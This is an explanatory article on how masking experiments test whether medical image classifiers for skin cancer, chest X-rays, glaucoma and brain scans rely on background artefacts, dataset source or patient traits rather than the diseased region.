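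Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, and a network that gives every picture the same score gets 0.5. This difference affects how to read the results of a 2026 study by Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* reports accuracies of up to 93% for four networks trained on patches of 20 × 20 pixels from the corners and centres of pictures in 13 cancer datasets, and compares them with a chance level of 50%. But on one set of skin photographs, all four networks scored 93.42% on all four corners, which suggests that they gave every picture the same answer. On another skin set, described as balanced, the networks scored about 63% on the patches but found at most 8.2% of the cancers. With equal classes, a network that misses that many cancers can score at most about 54%, so the test set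 must have been unbalanced. Several of the 13 datasets also consist of microscope pictures, in which a corner patch usually shows tissue rather than background.

### Skin lesions under a growing box

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the evidence for melanoma, a skin cancer, in three steps. They painted the lesion black up to its outline, then covered it with a black box to hide its border. To hide the lesion's size, they then enlarged the box to at least 250 × 250 pixels, which covers 70% of a picture 299 pixels wide.

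The study used 872 photographs from the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, which gathers pictures from several clinics. Each time the researchers removed more of the picture, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on pictures altered in the same way, so the experiment measures the signal in the background. The AUC fell as more was removed, but it was still above 0.67 with 70% of the picture covered. Completely black pictures gave 0.50, which is chance level.

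The researchers chose 0.67 as a benchmark because 157 German dermatologists had reached it on 100 unaltered photographs. The comparison exaggerates the result because the dermatologists judged different pictures and the Atlas contains many textbook cases. A standard checklist of visible features reached 0.917 on the Atlas. The more useful baseline is 0.5, and the scores on the covered pictures were clearly above it.

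Another of their experiments also suggests that the networks were not learning dermatology. They trained a network on maps of five patterns that dermatologists look for in a lesion, and it did worse than networks trained on the skin around the lesion. Adding the maps to the full photographs did not help.

Bissoto and colleagues blame artefacts such as dark corners, marker ink, gel bubbles and rulers. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) reports that black frames and ruler marks correlate strongly with whether a lesion is benign or malignant. When Bissoto and colleagues trained on ISIC and tested on the Atlas, the AUC dropped, but the networks still beat chance without the lesion. They conclude that the two collections may share a bias. They consider it unlikely that the remaining skin holds real evidence, because the medical checklists can't be applied without the lesion.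 But those checklists mostly describe the lesion, while dermatologists also consider the patient's age and where on the body the lesion is. The surrounding skin could reveal something about both.

### Chest X-rays without the lungs

In most early COVID-19 studies, all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one public collection and the other X-rays came from elsewhere, so a network could separate the classes by recognising the collection. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how easily a network could do this. They took 144 X-rays from the COVID-19 collection and many more from three other sets, scaled each so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, and covered the middle with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet to identify the source of each X-ray.

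The AUC for telling any two sources apart was between 0.928 and 0.999. It stayed between 0.921 and 0.997 with the contrast evened out, the pictures trimmed to disguise their proportions and a smaller square. But the AUC measures only ranking, and with the largest square the network assigned just 88 of the 144 COVID-19 pictures to the right source.

The experiment shows that the sources are recognisable without the lungs, but not that any published COVID-19 classifier relied on this. For that reason, Maguolo and Nanni ask researchers to report a source-detecting baseline next to their results. They also trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, leaving one of the three other sets out of training and using it for the negative test cases. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36, depending on the set. The last score is below chance because the omitted set contains only children's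 X-rays, which looked unlike the training negatives, so the network tended to classify them as COVID-19.

Keeping only the lungs does not remove dataset bias. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, reached 91.5% accuracy on automatically outlined lungs. This was the lowest score of their three set-ups, but they considered that set-up the most explainable. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) kept only the heart and lungs, and a ResNet-50 still identified the source dataset with 98.96% accuracy. A scanner affects how the lungs look as well as their surroundings. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020) reviewed 61 studies of COVID-19 imaging models and found none of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or bias.

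Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) avoided mixing sources in *Mask of truth* by using X-rays from a single collection, PadChest, of which 93,203 had usable lung masks. They trained networks to detect five conditions from either the full images or one of four masked versions. The masked versions had either the lungs or everything else removed, along the lungs' outline or a box around them. The team tested each network on all five versions.

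With the box blacked out in both training and testing, the AUC was at least 0.85 for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and 0.74 for pneumonia. Some of this performance could come from facts about the patient that show in any part of the image. To estimate how much, the researchers trained a simple model on only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. Its AUC was 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the pixels outside the box contain additional information. They describe splitting the data randomly by image rather than by patient, so a network might also have recognised some patients from training by their bones or build.

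For all five conditions, networks trained on full images performed better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs kept. This is less alarming than it sounds, because cut-out lungs on a black background look very different from the images used in training. Performance was much better when Sourget and colleagues kept the whole box around the lungs. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that tight lung masks also lowered performance, and that a wider margin recovered part of the loss.

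The lung outline is a poor mask for some of these conditions, because effusion lies outside the lungs and cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which the outline leaves in full view. The box covers most of both. Radiologists' markings give an idea of what it leaves out. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) drew a region around the heart and lungs with a small margin and found that it contained, on average, 96.3% to 99.0% of each marked finding in three collections. Signs that radiologists would mark therefore probably explain little of the 0.74 for pneumonia.

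A radiology resident with five years of experience also read 75 of the PadChest pictures under the different masks. In the pictures with the lungs masked out, he found two of the 35 instances of the conditions. One was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

### Eye photographs without the optic disc

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and especially how much of the disc is taken up by its central hollow, the cup. Sourget and colleagues ran the same five tests on 1,345 eye photographs from the Chákṣu dataset. When training and test pictures had the same masking, the AUC was 0.68 on full pictures, 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 with the disc removed along its outline and 0.44 with a box covering it. These results suggest that the networks need the disc to detect glaucoma.

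A larger study found the opposite. Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, used 13,551 photographs from the eye clinic of University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. They covered the disc with a black circle and trained new networks for each circle size. The AUC was 0.94 without a circle and 0.88 with a circle 30% as wide as the picture, somewhat wider than the average disc. With a circle 60% as wide as the picture, it was still 0.87.

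Hemelings and colleagues argue that the networks detect real damage. Glaucoma thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads from the disc across the retina, and doctors can see this in photographs only after about half of the layer is gone. When the disc was covered, heat maps of the influential pixels highlighted the areas above and below the disc, where this layer is thickest. The photographs came from one hospital and one type of camera, so differences between camera types can't explain the result. On 1,200 photographs from another collection, REFUGE, the network scored 0.87 with the disc visible and 0.80 with the largest circle covering it.

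Age is harder to rule out. Networks can estimate age from eye photographs, and glaucoma patients tend to be older. Hemelings and colleagues think that their network makes only limited use of age because its AUC is higher than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma, but the two measures are on different scales. In their data, the share of cases with glaucoma rises from zero below age 20 to 82% at age 80 and above. Ranking the cases by the five age bands in their table, without the images, would give an AUC of about 0.78. The heat maps are some evidence that the networks use more than age, but a comparison of patients of the same age would be much stronger evidence.

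### Hospital marks, patient traits and signs of disease

A network that scores well without the diseased part may be using quirks of the recording or signs of real disease outside the mask. Researchers usually separate the two by testing on images from another hospital, where a quirk of one scanner should no longer help, as with the radar vehicles in new scenes. Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on outside collections, ChestX-ray14 for the chest conditions and AIROGS for glaucoma. The table gives the AUC for four of the six conditions.

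| Network trained on | Effusion | Pneumonia | Enlarged heart | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Organ removed, outline | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Organ removed, box | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Only the box kept | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Only the organ kept, outline | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The networks trained without the organ scored close to 0.5 on outside pictures, which fits the view that they had learned local quirks. However, the outside pictures were unmasked, so these networks were tested on a new hospital and an unfamiliar kind of picture at the same time. Networks trained on only the organ, the medically relevant part, also scored close to 0.5. Testing each network on outside pictures masked in the same way as its training pictures would have separated the two effects, as Hemelings and colleagues did with REFUGE.

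A cue that passes such a test may still not be medically useful. Age predicts glaucoma at every hospital, and a chest drain predicts a collapsed lung at every hospital because doctors insert the drain to treat it. A network that relies on the drain will work elsewhere but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues found a similar case in their heat maps, where a pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart.

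Researchers can also test whether a network's features contain information about the hospital where a scan was made. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* took a network that detects Parkinson's disease from brain scans with 74% accuracy and retrained only its last layer. On 1,880 scans from 41 centres, the retrained network identified the scanner type with 79% accuracy and the centre with 71%. This shows that the information is available to the final layer, but not that the diagnosis depends on it.

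Planting a false cue gives more direct evidence, since the experimenter knows that it has no medical meaning. *Look at What Matters* (2026) added a white marker to the corner of eye photographs, outside the retina, and checked whether networks that grade diabetic eye disease changed their grades. The method first picked out the retina by brightness, so its mask included much of the marker. After the researchers limited the mask to the largest connected region, the marker changed the grade in at most 0.5% of pictures. The networks could still depend on a marker inside the retina.

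*RoentMod* changes the disease instead of the background. It adds one disease to a healthy X-ray and measures how a network's scores for other diseases change. In existing networks, some of those scores rose, which suggests that the networks use one disease as a cue for another.

### Masks that carry the diagnosis

Doctors use a lesion's outline and size in diagnosis, so a mask that follows the lesion can reveal the diagnosis. In the skin experiment, the AUC fell when a box replaced the outline, as expected if the silhouette had been helping. The size of the largest boxes could still reveal melanomas, because Bissoto and colleagues kept boxes larger than 250 pixels where a lesion needed one, and melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions.

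Sourget and colleagues tested for a leak in the eye photographs by enlarging the mask for only the glaucoma cases. For the network trained on the disc alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the network seems to have learned a misleading rule, even though its other scores had looked reasonable. Enlarging the mask also exposes a thin ring of retina that the training pictures lacked, and the network may have reacted to that. Hemelings and colleagues avoided the problem by using a circle of the same size for every patient.

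Even routine image preparation can create a leak. Before analysing brain scans, researchers usually remove the skull by computer, which leaves the outline of the brain. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that this outline can be used to classify the scans. They recommend warping the scans to align the brain contours, which removes the effect.

Another control is to give the network the wrong masks. Sherif, Elsayed and Deif (2026), in *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, predicted thyroid cancer from ultrasound pictures. Giving a network the lesion mask as an extra input improved its results, but a test with shuffled masks indicated that the gain was prone to shortcuts. Their own model uses the mask to cut out the lesion and combines it with the full picture, and its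 AUC fell by only 0.001 with shuffled masks. But in this test they swapped masks between pictures of the same patient, so the masks could still reveal the size and shape of that patient's nodules. Swapping masks between patients with and without cancer would be a stricter test.

### Masked controls in recent studies

Masked controls have not become a routine part of reporting. Sherif and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that explicit shortcut analysis remains underreported in thyroid ultrasound research. Their own study addresses that gap, but other recent work supports the claim, since most masking tests come from studies of bias. Researchers who build diagnostic models more often use masks to try to improve the models than to test them. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026), for example, trained a network on skin lesions cut out and placed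 on a white background to see whether more attention to the lesion improves diagnosis.

Regulation does not seem to have closed the gap. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act, World Health Organization guidelines and US oversight of medical devices all stress robustness, fairness and transparency. A developer can address those broad aims without testing a network on images with the diseased part removed.
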